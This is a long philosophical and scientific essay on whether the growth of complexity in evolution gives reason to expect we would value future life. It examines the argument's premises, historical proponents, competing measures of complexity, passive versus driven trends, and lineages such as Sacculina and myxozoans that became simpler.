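# Does the growth of complexity in evolution give us reason to expect that we would value future life?

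## What is the argument, and what must be true for it to work?

Life on Earth began as single cells, and for most of its history it consisted of little else. Animals with nervous systems came late, and animals that can wonder about their own future came later still. Some people take hope from this, reasoning that if the path to humans ran from simple to complex and from mindless to intelligent, then whatever comes after humans should be more complex and intelligent still, and therefore better, even by the standards of people alive today. Biologists can check the history, but whether more complex life would be better is an ethical question, and most of the difficulty is in justifying the step from the historical claim to the ethical one.

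Much of the inference's appeal comes from how people rank living things. Most people value a human above a dog, a dog above a worm, and a worm above a bacterium. Our ancestors evolved in a similar order, from single cells to small soft-bodied animals to small furry mammals, and most people would probably value the later ones more. The dogs, worms and bacteria alive today are not our ancestors, and they come from lineages that have been evolving for as long as ours. But because the two orders are similar, it is easy to picture humans as one stage in a progression that will continue to something better.

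Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Complexity and intelligence have grown over the history of life.
2. They will go on growing in our successors.
3. Present values rank life forms by complexity or intelligence, or by something that rises with them.
4. So we should expect to value our successors more than we value present life.

Complexity here means the number of different kinds of parts in an organism and the number of levels those parts form, such as proteins inside cells, cells inside organs, and organs inside an animal. Successors are the life forms that come after present humans, whether or not they descend from us. They include our great-grandchildren, a species that evolves from rats after we have gone, and thinking machines if anyone builds them. Present values are what humans alive now actually care about for its own sake, not what they might care about after years of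 reflection. A thing has intrinsic value if it has value for its own sake, apart from anything it brings about, so yeast's usefulness to bakers doesn't affect its place in the ranking above.

### What each step needs

The forecast and the claim about the past are both empirical, and can be assessed using fossils, genomes and a theory of why complexity changes. The claim about ranking is evaluative, but it concerns the values people actually hold, so a psychologist could test it with a survey. A survey could not settle whether people are *right* to rank life that way, so its result would matter little to a reader who thinks present values are badly mistaken.

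The argument about successors needs an expectation, meaning a judgement about the likely outcomes weighted by how likely they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, which deals with moral and political progress in human societies and not with biology, distinguishes thinkers such as Hegel, for whom progress was inevitable, from those who thought it merely possible. Few philosophers now defend the claim that there is or will be progress everywhere and in a straight line. The argument doesn't need a law of history, but it does need more than possibility, because almost anything is possible, including successors that resemble algae.

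The argument needs more than a forecast that complexity will rise on average, because expected value can fall even when expected complexity rises. Suppose, for illustration, that complexity has a single score, that present life scores 100, and that value is the square root of that score. Present life then has a value of 10. If our successors are equally likely to score 170 or 40, their expected complexity is 105, which is higher than ours, but their expected value is about 9.7, which is lower. When extra complexity brings diminishing returns, a large loss of complexity can outweigh an equally likely and slightly larger gain.

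Human, dog, worm and bacterium fall in the same order whether we rank them by complexity or by likeness to us, so the ranking can't show which of the two we value. The two explanations agree about life up to humans but disagree about what might come after. If we value dogs above worms for their complexity, a being far more complex than a human should rank above us. But if we value dogs because something in how they play and grieve is familiar, a being very unlike humans may rank near the worm, even if it is more complex than we are. *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?*, a post from the effective altruism community, takes the likeness view (a paperclipper is an imagined machine that cares only about making paperclips). On that view, the experiences of animals and other beings matter insofar as they resemble human experience, and many futures after humanity have little worth. Someone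 who holds this view can accept both the history of growing complexity and the forecast that it will continue, and still reject the conclusion that we would value future life.

Ranking creatures also isn't enough to rank futures. People who would save a human before a dog don't thereby think it good to create a human who will live in agony. The everyday ranking compares kinds of creature, while the conclusion is about the lives those creatures will lead and how many of them there will be. We can't infer either from their greater complexity alone.

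### Direction and progress

Much of the argument's persuasive force comes from the word "progress", which means a trend that is also an improvement by some standard. A trend, or direction, is a change that keeps going the same way, as when iron rusts or populations age. McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary Success*, a chapter on what it could mean for a species to succeed, recommends "trend" to anyone who wants to describe evolution without approving of it, since "success" and "progress" imply approval whether the speaker intends it or not.

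One of the trends he lists, citing the biologist Francisco Ayala, is growth in the ability to sense the environment. Eagles do this much better than clams, so by that standard the change from clam-like animals to eagles was progress. But it would take a separate argument to show that people value eagles more *because* of their eyesight, or that they would want a future full of creatures with even better eyesight.

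McShea also describes how discussions slip from one standard of complexity to another. A writer begins by treating complexity as the number of levels of parts within wholes, shows that this number has increased over the history of life, and then claims that humans represent a new level of complexity because we have language. Language may make us complex in some sense, but it isn't a level of parts within wholes, so the evidence for the trend in levels doesn't support the claim about us. The argument above is open to the same mistake because it mentions complexity and intelligence together. Evidence that bodies have acquired more kinds of cell is not evidence that minds have become more intelligent. And if people value something else, such as friendship, the argument must also connect friendship with whichever quantity has been rising.

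Shanahan (2012), in *Evolutionary Progress*, thinks that careful definitions of "direction" and "improvement" would settle much, though not all, of the quarrel among biologists, and that a moderate form of evolutionary progress is scientifically respectable. Even if he is right, improvement by a biologist's standard need not be improvement by ours. In his essay *Reflections on Progress*, Aldous Huxley points out that a species might achieve biological progress at the expense of its individual members, considered as personalities, and that by human standards this would be a fall to something subhuman. McShea makes the general point that even if nature somehow favours complexity, we can still favour simplicity.

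McShea goes further and says that success by the standard of the evolutionary process isn't even relevant to success by the standard of human preferences. This seems right if it means only that no description of what evolution promotes entails that we should like it. But it is too strong as a claim about evidence, because one thing can be evidence for another without entailing it, as smoke is for fire. If the things we value have risen along with complexity, and there is some reason for the connection to last, then a forecast of greater complexity is evidence about how much we would value the result. Defenders of the argument should grant that the connection is contingent and look for evidence that it holds.

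### Who has made the argument

Most of the best-known statements of the idea contain only parts of the argument. In *Progress* (1857), Herbert Spencer described organic development as a change from the homogeneous to the heterogeneous, as when the uniform tissue of an embryo divides into distinct organs, and declared this the law of all progress, from the formation of the Earth onwards. This supplies the argument's claim about the past and, since Spencer thought he had found a law, its forecast. It doesn't show that anyone values heterogeneity. Spencer implied approval by calling the change "progress", and the philosopher G. E. Moore later criticized him for this.

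Near the end of *On the Origin of Species*, published two years after Spencer's essay, Darwin wrote that "all corporeal and mental endowments will tend to progress towards perfection". This falls short of the full argument, because the perfection is for the creature that has the endowment. Darwin's reason for expecting progress was that natural selection works solely by and for the good of each being. A tapeworm that evolved a better grip on the gut would be progressing in this sense. Darwin also called the production of the higher animals the most exalted object we can conceive. That is a value judgement, but it is about what evolution had already produced, and it doesn't imply that we would value what evolution produces next.

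The evaluative claim gets its clearest early statement from Julian Huxley, in *Essays of a Biologist* (1923). A review in The Spectator (1923) quoted him as saying that evolution's main direction had produced "an increasing intensity of qualities which we are unanimous in calling valuable". His claim relies on that agreement, but even if everyone agreed, they would be agreeing about qualities that evolution has already produced, not ones they have never met. Huxley also didn't think we could get our goals from evolution. McShea quotes a 1936 paper by Huxley that calls any purpose we find in evolution merely apparent and says that if humanity wants a purpose for its future, it must formulate one itself.

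Later proponents have made bolder predictions. In *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), the futurist John Smart argues that human and technological networks grow "increasingly good" the longer they survive, as a function of their complexity. He expects life that is no longer biological to arise on every Earthlike planet and to be more ethical and empathic than biological life could ever be. His main evidence is historical. Steven Pinker and others have argued that people have become less violent over time, and Smart suggests that a hidden ethics of networks explains this. He rightly says that little science exists to prove or disprove any of these claims, so the link between complexity and goodness remains a conviction supported by one contested trend.

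A similar view appears in the comments on Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, an exchange between Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an AI safety research institute, and the AI developer Ben Goertzel. A commenter whom others call timtyler expects superintelligences to be "super-moral", because he thinks that evolution improves morality as well as science and technology. When others accuse him of assuming that the past will repeat itself, he replies that projecting a trend is forecasting, and concedes that such forecasts can fail. He adds that evolution produced the value around us now and will produce any that comes later. But he counts deliberate design as part of evolution, and humans as part of the process rather than an alternative to it. Under that definition, any future value will come from evolution, so his claim would hold even if the future had hardly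 any value.

Smart and timtyler also both predict that our successors will *behave* well, whereas the argument set out above concerns how much we would value the successors themselves. Good conduct is surely one of the things that people value in others, but it differs from the worth of a life to the one who lives it. A machine that feels nothing might be perfectly courteous without having a life that is worth anything to it.

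Another version of the idea makes no prediction. Its defenders point out that nothing in the history of life suggests that humans are the best that life can produce, and that we may stand to the most valuable possible beings roughly as a flatworm stands to us. They deny that anything guarantees that life will reach that level. This version still ranks beings by value and appeals to the historical record, but without a prediction it can't support the conclusion that we should *expect* to value what comes next. It does support the claim that a great deal is at stake in whether we reach that level.

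### Valuable, valued, and left alone

If the argument succeeds, people are likely to confuse three claims: that our successors will be valuable, that present humans would value them, and that we have no reason to steer what comes next.

The argument as stated claims only that present humans would value our successors, which is different from claiming that our successors will be valuable. A moral realist, who believes in moral truths that don't depend on what anyone happens to value, can hold that our successors will be magnificent and that we would find them repellent because our taste is too narrow. We might also adore beings who are worth less than we think. Someone who defends the argument by saying that future beings will have a worth we can't yet appreciate has therefore given up the claim that made the argument striking, that the future will be better *even by our present standards*.

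In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Nick Bostrom (2004) describes a closely related belief that he calls the Panglossian view, after the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. It holds that evolution's past record gives good grounds for thinking that it will continue to lead in desirable directions. Bostrom includes under "evolution" the spread and change of ideas and technologies as well as of genes. He rejects the view and argues that complexity could keep rising while everything we value disappears. His definition is useful here because it isolates the step from evolution's past record to trust in its future. A Panglossian can take that step because things have gone well so far, without thinking that complexity is what makes a life good.

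The claim that we have no reason to steer is much stronger than the other two. It needs a further premise, either that no intervention could improve on the default or that attempts to improve on it would tend to make things worse. Few proponents hold this claim. Huxley wanted humanity to set its own purpose. Smart says that imagining dystopias and asking how to prevent them is as important as having positive visions. When another commenter suggested that people were reading timtyler as saying that nobody needs to be careful in building artificial minds, he replied that he hadn't meant to imply that.

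The belief that advancement brings goodness can still make people less cautious. Smart describes the Russian astronomer Alexander Zaitsev, who from 1999 used a radio telescope in Ukraine to send greetings to nearby stars. Zaitsev asked nobody's permission and consulted few people. He believed that any civilisation able to receive the messages would be more advanced than ours and inherently more good. At a conference in 2010, the writer David Brin argued against him that there should be international debate before anyone transmits. Zaitsev's aliens aren't our successors, but he made the same inference that a more advanced civilisation would be more good.

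*Excerpt from Ishmael by Daniel Quinn…*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closer to applying the thought to ourselves. It compares humans to a jellyfish that once stood on the top rung of the evolutionary ladder, and asks whether by trying so hard to preserve humanity we might prevent the next step up. The post does not recommend that we step aside, but its question shows how the conclusion about steering can be reversed. If the next step is valuable enough and our survival would prevent it, the argument would give us a reason to interfere with our own survival, which is a drastic form of steering.

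Even a defender who is sure that our successors will be better than us has a reason to care which successors arrive. Carl, another commenter in the Muehlhauser and Goertzel thread, considers the resources a society has left after meeting the demands of competition. Future beings might spend a far smaller share of these than we do on anything we would recognise as good, yet still produce more good because technology and space colonisation had made them so rich. Carl suggests that we might judge such beings against what others could have done with the same wealth, and on that test they could do badly.

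## Has life become more complex, and what caused the increase?

The argument starts from the claim that life has become more complex. Hardly anyone disputes the weakest form of this claim, which is that the most complex organisms are more complex than they used to be. For a long time they were single cells, and now they include oak trees and octopuses. Biologists disagree about whether the rest of life has also become more complex, and about whether something drove the increase or it happened by chance. The second disagreement matters for the argument's forecast, because a driving force that still operates would be a better reason to expect more complexity than a past increase that happened by chance.

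### What should we count?

McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, distinguishes four kinds of complexity in animals: the number of kinds of part, the number of levels of parts within wholes, the number of different interactions in development, and the length of the chains in which early developmental events set off more specific ones. One animal can be more complex than another in some of these ways and less complex in others. For example, a trilobite could have fewer kinds of part than a human but more interactions among them. McShea therefore doubts that anyone can say which animal is more complex *overall*.

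On his definition, a wrecked car is as complex as a working one because it has as many different parts. He knew that many people would find this perverse, but he accepted it because working out what complexity is by studying the creatures whose abilities impress us risks circularity. Humans would then come out near the top whatever the history of life was like. By his own standard, he knew of no reliable evidence that humans are especially complex in body or development. The human brain is surely complex in some way, but so are the branching tentacles of fan worms, and nobody had a scale for comparing them.

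Genome size, which might seem a neutral measure of complexity, correlates poorly with how "advanced" an animal seems. Early geneticists had expected the animals they thought most advanced to need the most DNA. The estimates of gene number available to McShea also put humans in the same range as lungfish. He points out that simple things can have complicated instructions, as with mayonnaise, a uniform substance with a very complex recipe.

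Counting an organ's parts and measuring how evenly they are divided can also give conflicting results. *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* (Li, Brinkworth and colleagues, 2023) scores the backbones of 1,136 living mammal species, partly by how evenly the vertebrae are divided among the neck, chest and lower back. The southern long-nosed armadillo has 7, 9 and 5 vertebrae in these regions and scores 0.97 out of 1 for evenness. Hoffmann's two-toed sloth has 32 vertebrae in the same regions, 11 more than the armadillo, but 23 of them are in the chest and it scores 0.69.

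Whales rank among the most complex mammals when Li and colleagues score the chest and lower back, because many whales have similar numbers of vertebrae in each. But *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* (Jones, Angielczyk and Pierce, 2019), which studied the shapes of vertebrae, points out that a whale's vertebrae are highly uniform. So a whale's backbone is complex if we measure how its vertebrae divide into regions, but simple if we measure how much they differ in shape. The paper also mentions that the lineage leading to mammals lost skull bones, although its vertebrae became more varied.

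Some biologists think that counting body parts fails to capture the complexity that matters. In *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory*, Veit, Gascoigne and Salguero-Gómez (2025) propose measuring how many routes an organism's life cycle offers to survival and reproduction, and how much each route contributes. They call this teleonomic, or goal-directed, complexity, though the "goal" is only the reproductive success for which natural selection has shaped the organism. A salmon that breeds once and dies has a fairly simple strategy. The "immortal" jellyfish *Turritopsis dohrnii* has a complex one, since it reproduces both sexually and asexually and can return from its mature form to its immature one. But a salmon has many more kinds of cell than a jellyfish, so counting cell types ranks the two animals in the opposite order.

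Veit and colleagues believe that goal-directed complexity has increased ever since life began, and that this increase persuaded many biologists that evolution was progressive. Their paper is a plan for testing the idea, and they say there is very little evidence for or against a general trend. They also give examples of reversals, such as long-lived plants evolving to breed once and die within a season.

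Measuring complexity by shape gives yet another ranking. Dera, Nardin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping life’s disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space*, turned 944 specimens of 839 living species, from bacteria to trees, into black silhouettes. They thinned each silhouette to a skeleton of lines, then measured how densely and how unevenly the silhouette and the skeleton filled their space. Single-celled organisms with tiny bodies and long, thin spines had the most unevenly distributed body mass. These cells rank above a horse in unevenness of shape, although they rank below a jellyfish in levels of organisation.

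### The most complex organism, the average and the typical one

Once we have chosen a measure of complexity, we still have to decide whether to track its maximum, average or median across species. Imagine a world of 1,000 species, each with a single kind of cell. If one of them evolves into an animal with 100 kinds, the maximum rises from 1 to 100, but the average rises only to about 1.1 and the median stays at 1. We could truthfully call this either a hundredfold increase in complexity or almost no change.

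On Earth, the evidence is strongest for an increase in life's maximum complexity. Cells with nuclei arose from unions of simpler cells, and animals and plants arose when cells with nuclei stayed together after dividing. Each of these events added a level of parts within wholes, and McShea treats the rise in the maximum as uncontroversial. Bacteria remained small, simple and enormously abundant, so the typical organism is still a single cell if we count individuals.

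The record within the animals is patchier. McShea reviews a 1993 study by Valentine and colleagues, which plotted the number of cell types in living animals against the date when each animal's body plan first appeared. The maximum rises over time. But biologists have studied the cells of humans and other vertebrates far more closely than those of other animals, and closer study reveals finer distinctions between cell types. The counts also come only from living animals, so they would miss any group that once had more cell types than its survivors do. McShea thought the data showed an early rise in both the maximum and the average, but he could not rule out that little had changed since.

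His other measures gave mixed results. Among water-dwelling arthropods, the number of kinds of leg rose over roughly the first half of the past 540 million years and then levelled off. The wavy seams in the shells of ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid, grew more intricate over the first half of the group's history and then, on average, slightly less so. Living in colonies became more common among sponges and less common among corals. McShea said that if he had to choose, he would conclude that some kinds of complexity had increased in animals, but he thought the evidence justified only "an emphatic agnosticism".

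### A random walk with a floor

The maximum and average complexity of life can both rise even if nothing favours complexity. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould compared the history of life to a drunkard staggering at random outside a bar. The drunkard is as likely to lurch one way as the other, but the wall of the bar blocks him on one side, so he tends to end up further from it as the night goes on. For living things, the wall is the minimum complexity an organism needs to survive. Life began close to that limit, so it could spread only towards greater complexity. *Complexity, Natural Selection and the Evolution of Life and Humans* (Ekstig 2014) describes Gould's comparison but disputes it.

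A simple calculation illustrates how far such a process can go, although complexity doesn't come in equal steps, and real lineages split and die out. In this example, 1,000 lineages start at a complexity of zero, the minimum. At each step, a lineage moves up or down by one with equal chance, except that a lineage at zero can only move up. After n steps, the average complexity is about √(2n/π), which is about 80 for 10,000 steps. By then, the most complex of the 1,000 lineages will typically have reached roughly 330.

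Most lineages end far below the record holder, and half are below about 67. Around 160 of the 1,000 are within 20 steps of the floor, while only about 18 are between 200 and 220. Any band near the floor contains more lineages than an equally wide band higher up. If the walk runs four times as long, the average and the maximum both double, but the lineages are still most crowded at the bottom. Someone who traced only the record holder's ancestry would see what looked like a long climb with occasional setbacks, even though the lineage's next step is as likely to go down as up.

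Life roughly fits this pattern, with a vast number of simple organisms and a few elaborate ones. But a weak upward push would produce a similar pattern, so the fit doesn't show that life's history was undirected. If each step has a 51 per cent chance of going up, the average after 10,000 steps is about 220, and a handful of the 1,000 lineages are still within 20 steps of the floor. Biologists therefore have to look at more than the overall pattern to find out whether there was a push.

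### Telling a push from a wander

Biologists call a trend passive if changes have no preferred direction and the average or maximum rises only because lineages spread away from a lower limit. They call it driven if increases are more likely than decreases across lineages. A driven trend needn't come from natural selection, since a bias in how mutations affect bodies would also make increases more likely. McShea describes two ways to tell these trends apart.

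One test for a driven trend is to look at the simplest members of a group. If they become more complex while the group is growing more diverse, the trend is probably driven, because in an undirected walk some lineages stay near the floor. Suppose each step in the walk had a 55 per cent chance of going up. After 10,000 steps the average would be about 1,000, and even the lowest of the 1,000 lineages would be near 700. A minimum that stays put is less informative, because the minimum hardly moved in the walk with a 51 per cent chance of going up, even though that walk was driven. So the survival of bacteria doesn't refute the idea that complexity has been driven upwards.

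The other test is to compare ancestors with their descendants and count how often complexity rose. A passive trend should produce about as many decreases as increases, as long as the ancestors were well above the minimum possible complexity. A lineage that starts near the minimum will mostly become more complex whether or not anything is driving the increase.

Li and colleagues use another test, based on the shape of the distribution. A group that spreads away from a floor will have a skewed distribution, with a long tail of complex species. But a subgroup that started high above the floor can spread in both directions, so its distribution should be roughly symmetrical. If these subgroups also have long upper tails, something has probably pushed complexity up in each of them. Biologists can therefore calculate how much of the whole group's skew comes from within its subgroups, and treat a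 large share as evidence of a driven trend.

### Limbs and backbones

The best evidence for a driven trend comes from crustaceans, the group that includes crabs, shrimps and woodlice. *Increasing morphological complexity in multiple parallel lineages of the Crustacea* (Adamowicz, Purvis and Wills, 2008) measures how much an animal's limbs differ from one another. An animal whose limbs are all alike scores low, and one with separate limbs for sensing, feeding and walking scores high. Scores rose over time across 66 major groups from the fossil record. The paper also pairs extinct groups from the Palaeozoic era, which ended about 250 million years ago, with living relatives. The living group was more complex in 10 or 11 of the 12 pairs, depending on which of five indices is used. If increases and decreases were equally likely, 10 or more increases out of 12 would happen about once in 50 tries.

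The ancient crustaceans may have been near the minimum complexity, though, where even an undirected process would mostly lead to increases, and the researchers say only that the trend was "probably driven". *Complexity in Crustaceans* (2009), a blog post about the study, raises another possibility, that groups with more varied limbs split into new groups more often and died out less often. This would increase the average even if individual lineages had no tendency to become more complex. The study did find that new groups had more varied limbs than their contemporaries, and that groups on their way to extinction had less varied ones. But this sorting can't explain why almost all the matched pairs moved in the same direction.

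The result also has a limited scope. A commenter on the blog post objects that the study covered only a minority of the relevant species because it left out insects, which evolved from within the crustaceans. Science 2.0 quotes Adamowicz as saying that the findings apply to animals with bodies made of repeated units, and that the trend "does not describe the history of all life". Even for arthropods as a whole, *Early evolvability in arthropod tagmosis exemplified by a new radiodont* accepts that bodies have become more specialised by region but describes the trend's origin and pace as poorly understood.

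McShea's own work on backbones supports a passive trend. In most fish, the vertebrae are much alike along the backbone, while in mammals they vary a great deal. The maximum complexity of the backbone has therefore risen among vertebrates, and the average almost certainly has too, while the minimum has stayed at about the level of fish. When McShea compared ancestors with descendants, he found no tendency for increases to outnumber decreases. However, he had to use living species in place of the ancestors, and Jones and colleagues say it is debatable how well such species represent them.

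Jones and colleagues compared fossils of 15 extinct relatives of mammals with 35 living mammals. They took up to 15 measurements of each vertebra and tested seven models of how the differences could have arisen. A random walk fitted the data badly, and a steady upward trend fitted even worse. In the best model, complexity stayed around one level, shifted to a higher one, and later shifted again. The larger shift came more than 250 million years ago with the cynodonts, the group from which mammals descend, and the smaller one came much later in a branch of the placental mammals. Two of the three measures of complexity rose over this history, but the third, how much neighbouring vertebrae differ, fell.

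Their explanation is that cynodonts were becoming more active. Lizards use some of the same muscles for running and breathing, and the two interfere with each other. Once a diaphragm took over much of the breathing, different regions of the backbone could specialise. Living mammals with higher metabolic rates tend to have more complex backbones, but after the researchers allowed for shared ancestry, metabolic rate accounted for only about 13 per cent of the variation. If this explanation is right, natural selection favoured more complex backbones in particular animals for a particular reason, which is different from a general push towards complexity.

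Li and colleagues found a more mixed result. They estimated the backbones of ancestral mammals from those of living species. On their main indices, increases in complexity outnumbered decreases and were larger on average, and their abstract describes this as "strong evidence of a trend towards increasing complexity". But only about 25 to 32 per cent of the skew came from within the subgroups, and they conclude that passive processes were primarily responsible, with some driven change. They say the crustacean study was the only one so far to support a driven increase in complexity across such a broad group.

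### What could have caused the increase?

The traditional explanation is natural selection. An animal with more kinds of part can divide labour among them, as a crab does with its limbs. Arms races could also favour complexity, since each improvement in a predator's weapons makes better defences more useful to its prey, and vice versa. McShea also describes an ecological argument that as species multiply, their niches become more complicated, and more complicated organisms evolve to fill them. If selection is the main cause, complexity should rise where extra parts improve performance and fall where their disadvantages outweigh their benefits. The backbone shifts that Jones and colleagues found fit this expectation. In 1996, however, McShea judged that none of the general reasons for expecting an increase had solid empirical support.

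Ekstig argues that selection can explain both why complexity has increased and why many lineages stay at the same level. A species that becomes more or less complex meets competitors already established at the neighbouring level, so selection usually keeps it where it is. A species at the top has no competitors above it, so it is freer to become more complex. Ekstig thinks Gould's random walk can't explain why most species hardly change for millions of years, because a drunkard wouldn't suddenly sober up and walk in a straight line parallel to the wall. But a drunkard who sleeps for most of the night and staggers only when awake will still tend to end up further from the wall. Long periods without change make a random walk slower, but they aren't evidence about whether it has a direction. Ekstig's claim that large falls in complexity are exceptional is more convincing, though he supports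 it with general observations and not with a count.

McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon have proposed that complexity tends to increase even without natural selection. They call this the zero-force evolutionary law. Twelve identical chairs will become less alike over the years because each picks up its own scratches. Similarly, body parts that start as copies of one another, such as vertebrae, should become more different as each undergoes its own random changes. The law implies that parts will diverge wherever selection and other constraints are weak, and that parts that stay alike for a long time must be held that way by selection or some other constraint.

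Researchers disagree about whether such a trend would be passive or driven. Jones and colleagues model it as a steady upward push, while Dera and colleagues say that complexity expands passively. They disagree partly because some people use "passive" to mean "without natural selection". But the answer also depends on how many parts there are. If two vertebrae start out equally long and each grows or shrinks at random, the difference in their lengths can't fall below zero. Once the difference is large, it is as likely to shrink as to grow, so it behaves like a random walk with a floor. When many vertebrae vary in many ways, there are more ways for them to become less alike than more alike, so increases in difference outnumber decreases even away from the floor. This upward push weakens as the parts become more different.

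Charles Lineweaver and colleagues, cited by Ekstig, object that variation without selection is only an increase in disorder. This is partly a dispute about words, since McShea deliberately defines complexity without reference to function. But the objection is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that the law explains eyes or brains, because parts can become more different without becoming more useful, just as scratches can make twelve chairs different without making them better to sit on. The law could still explain where selection gets its supply of different parts. And although a steady push fitted the backbone data badly, Jones and colleagues allow that the steps they found could come from an underlying push that constraints held back and then released.

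Constructive neutral evolution is another explanation that doesn't rely on selection. A protein that does its job alone may happen to stick to a second protein, with no effect on the organism. A mutation that would once have ruined the first protein may now be harmless, because the second one holds it in shape. If that mutation spreads, the organism needs two proteins to do what one did before, and it can't easily go back. In *Organismic complexity is just duct tape*, Khan describes related work by the biologist Michael Lynch, who argues that complexity can come from random events and not from any advantage it brings. On this view, we should find intricate machinery that works no better than simpler machinery elsewhere, and more of it in species with small populations, where chance more easily overrides weak selection.

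In 2023 a group that included planetary scientists and philosophers proposed a broader law. According to *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, a system's functional information will increase if many different configurations of the system undergo selection for one or more functions. Functional information measures how few of the possible configurations perform a function at least as well as a given one. If about one in 1,000 does, the functional information is about 10 bits, and if only one in a million does, about 20 bits. When selection favours better performance, fewer configurations are good enough, so functional information rises. The paper applies the law to physical and symbolic systems as well as living ones.

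Even if the law is true, it implies little about the number of parts in an organism. An enzyme can gain functional information by becoming much better at speeding up a reaction, without becoming larger or acquiring a new kind of part. The law also applies only while selection for the function continues.

In *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory*, Lynch (2025) complains that physicists, chemists and geologists have announced new principles of evolution while apparently unaware of biologists' existing theory, which includes mutation and random drift as well as selection. According to Why Evolution Is True's *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary “laws”* (2025), one idea he disputes is that natural selection inevitably makes organisms more complex.

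Root-Bernstein (2024), in *Evolution is not driven by and toward increasing information and complexity*, also objected to the proposal, partly because of how it used the phrase "selection for". Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, answered that this was a matter of semantics, because they hadn't meant that any agent drives nature towards a goal. They also argued that rising complexity is compatible with simple things being everywhere. That makes the law easier to reconcile with the success of bacteria, but it also means that the law, like Gould's walk, gives us no reason to expect the typical organism to become more complex.

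Dera and colleagues see no consensus among these explanations and think it plausible that several processes operate together at different scales. Their study of shapes also suggests that something works against complexity. They generated 15,389 artificial shapes to explore what was geometrically possible, and found that living things occupy only about 0.04 per cent of the resulting range of shapes. The exact figure depends on which artificial shapes they generated, but living things rarely combine dense masses with very thin, sparse branches. Physics explains part of this, since a large rounded body would collapse under its own weight on land, and long appendages that are too thin would break.

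The researchers suspect that mutation explains some of the rest. Simple forms need fewer instructions, and development can arrive at them in more ways, so random mutations should produce them more often. In models of how leaves and teeth develop, random mutations tended to simplify forms that were already complex. Maximum complexity can still rise despite this bias, which implies only that complex forms will be rare. But if the bias is widespread, a random walk with equal chances of going up and down overestimates how often lineages that are already complex become more so.

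The zero-force law and the simplicity bias therefore seem to conflict about what happens to a complex body when selection does not act on it. Both may be right, since a body's parts can grow less alike while its overall shape becomes simpler. Dera and colleagues think that the complexity of life's shapes has increased in steps as bodies grew larger, but all their specimens belong to living species. They say that it will be very difficult to separate the effects of selection from those of chance until someone measures complexity in the fossil record.

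## Does past growth give reason to expect more of it in our descendants?

Even if life's maximum complexity were certain to keep rising, we could infer little about any one lineage. In the earlier random walk with a floor, the highest complexity among the 1,000 lineages is typically about 330 after 10,000 steps and about 470 after 20,000. But a different lineage usually sets the new record, and the old record holder does not tend to rise.

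Suppose our lineage now has a complexity 300 steps above the floor. Over the next 10,000 steps, its expected change is less than a tenth of a step, because it has about one chance in 370 of reaching the floor in that time. It is about as likely to fall as to rise, with roughly one chance in six of ending above 400 and one in six of ending below 200. A lineage that starts on the floor can expect to gain about 80 over the same period. So the floor can explain why life grew more complex from single cells onwards, but it gives almost no reason to expect more growth in a lineage already far above it.

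Our successors needn't descend from us, so they will include whichever species holds the record for complexity. But that record belongs to one lineage in 1,000. It would justify expecting something remarkable to live somewhere, but not expecting our successors in general to be more complex than we are.

A driven trend would justify a forecast for our own lineage, provided that the push acts on it and continues. If each step has a 51 per cent chance of going up, a lineage that starts at 300 will on average reach 500 after 10,000 steps, and has about a 98 per cent chance of ending higher than it began. Over 100 steps, though, the same push gives it only a 54 per cent chance of ending higher and a 38 per cent chance of ending lower. The effect of the push grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the effect of chance grows with the square root, so a weak push becomes clear only after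 many steps. Nobody knows how many years of human evolution would correspond to a step.

There is little evidence of a driven trend towards complexity in our lineage. The best case for a driven trend concerns the limbs of crustaceans, while the evidence from mammals is mixed and concerns backbones rather than minds. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) gives reasons to doubt that selection favours intelligence everywhere. A more intelligent animal may need more energy and take longer to mature, and where life is dangerous it may die before it benefits from what it has learned. Selection would therefore keep pushing our descendants towards greater intelligence only while the benefits outweighed these disadvantages, and we can't yet describe the environments they will live in.

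### Lineages that became simpler

Victorian naturalists generally assumed that natural selection either improved an animal or left it as it was. In *Degeneration*, a lecture published in 1880, the zoologist E. Ray Lankester blamed this assumption on the old habit of arranging animals in a series from "lower" to "higher". He argued that selection can keep an organism's structure as it is, make it more complex, or make it simpler. He called simplification "degeneration", and thought it usually followed when new conditions made food and safety very easy to get. His main examples were parasites, but he also discussed animals that settle in one place, animals that feed on sunlight as plants do, and animals that have become extremely small.

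One of his examples was *Sacculina*, a relative of the barnacles that lives on crabs. It hatches as a swimming larva much like a young shrimp. A later larval stage injects an infectious stage into a crab, where it grows into a network of rootlets that absorb food. Martin, Lesny and colleagues (2022), in *Genomic Adaptations to an Endoparasitic Lifestyle in the Morphologically Atypical Crustacean*, describe an adult with no limbs, mouth, gut, or organs for breathing or excretion. The female's egg sac bulges out where a crab would carry its own eggs, and crabs of both sexes groom it as if it were theirs. This way of life probably goes back about 200 million years, so it isn't a short stage on the way to a more complex form. *Sacculina* is also a crustacean, so the group with the best evidence for a trend towards more varied limbs has also produced adults with no limbs.

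*Sacculina* has lost most of its kinds of part, so it is much simpler by the measure that the argument uses, but it has almost as many genes as barnacles that are not parasites. Martin and colleagues counted 25,117 protein-coding genes in *Sacculina*, against 25,580 and 27,080 in two non-parasitic barnacles. They also found 305 gene families that had changed significantly in size, 225 of which had expanded.

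Myxozoans are microscopic parasites that alternate between worms and fish, and both their bodies and their genomes have shrunk as they evolved. They belong to the same group as jellyfish and corals, but *Agent of Whirling Disease Meets Orphan Worm* reports that they have lost tissue layers, gut, nerve cells and sensory cells. Weber, Paulini and Blaxter (2025), in *Myxozoan parasite genomes assembled from contaminated host data*, report that one species, *Kudoa iwatai*, has lost more than two-thirds of the genes that its ancestors probably had. Not every myxozoan has lost so much. Guo, Atkinson and colleagues (2022), in *A myxozoan genome reveals mosaic evolution in a parasitic cnidarian*, studied a species with a larger genome and point out that some parasites have expanded the gene families they need for parasitism. But the loss of nerve cells matters for forecasts about intelligence because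 it shows that an animal lineage can acquire a nervous system and later lose it entirely.

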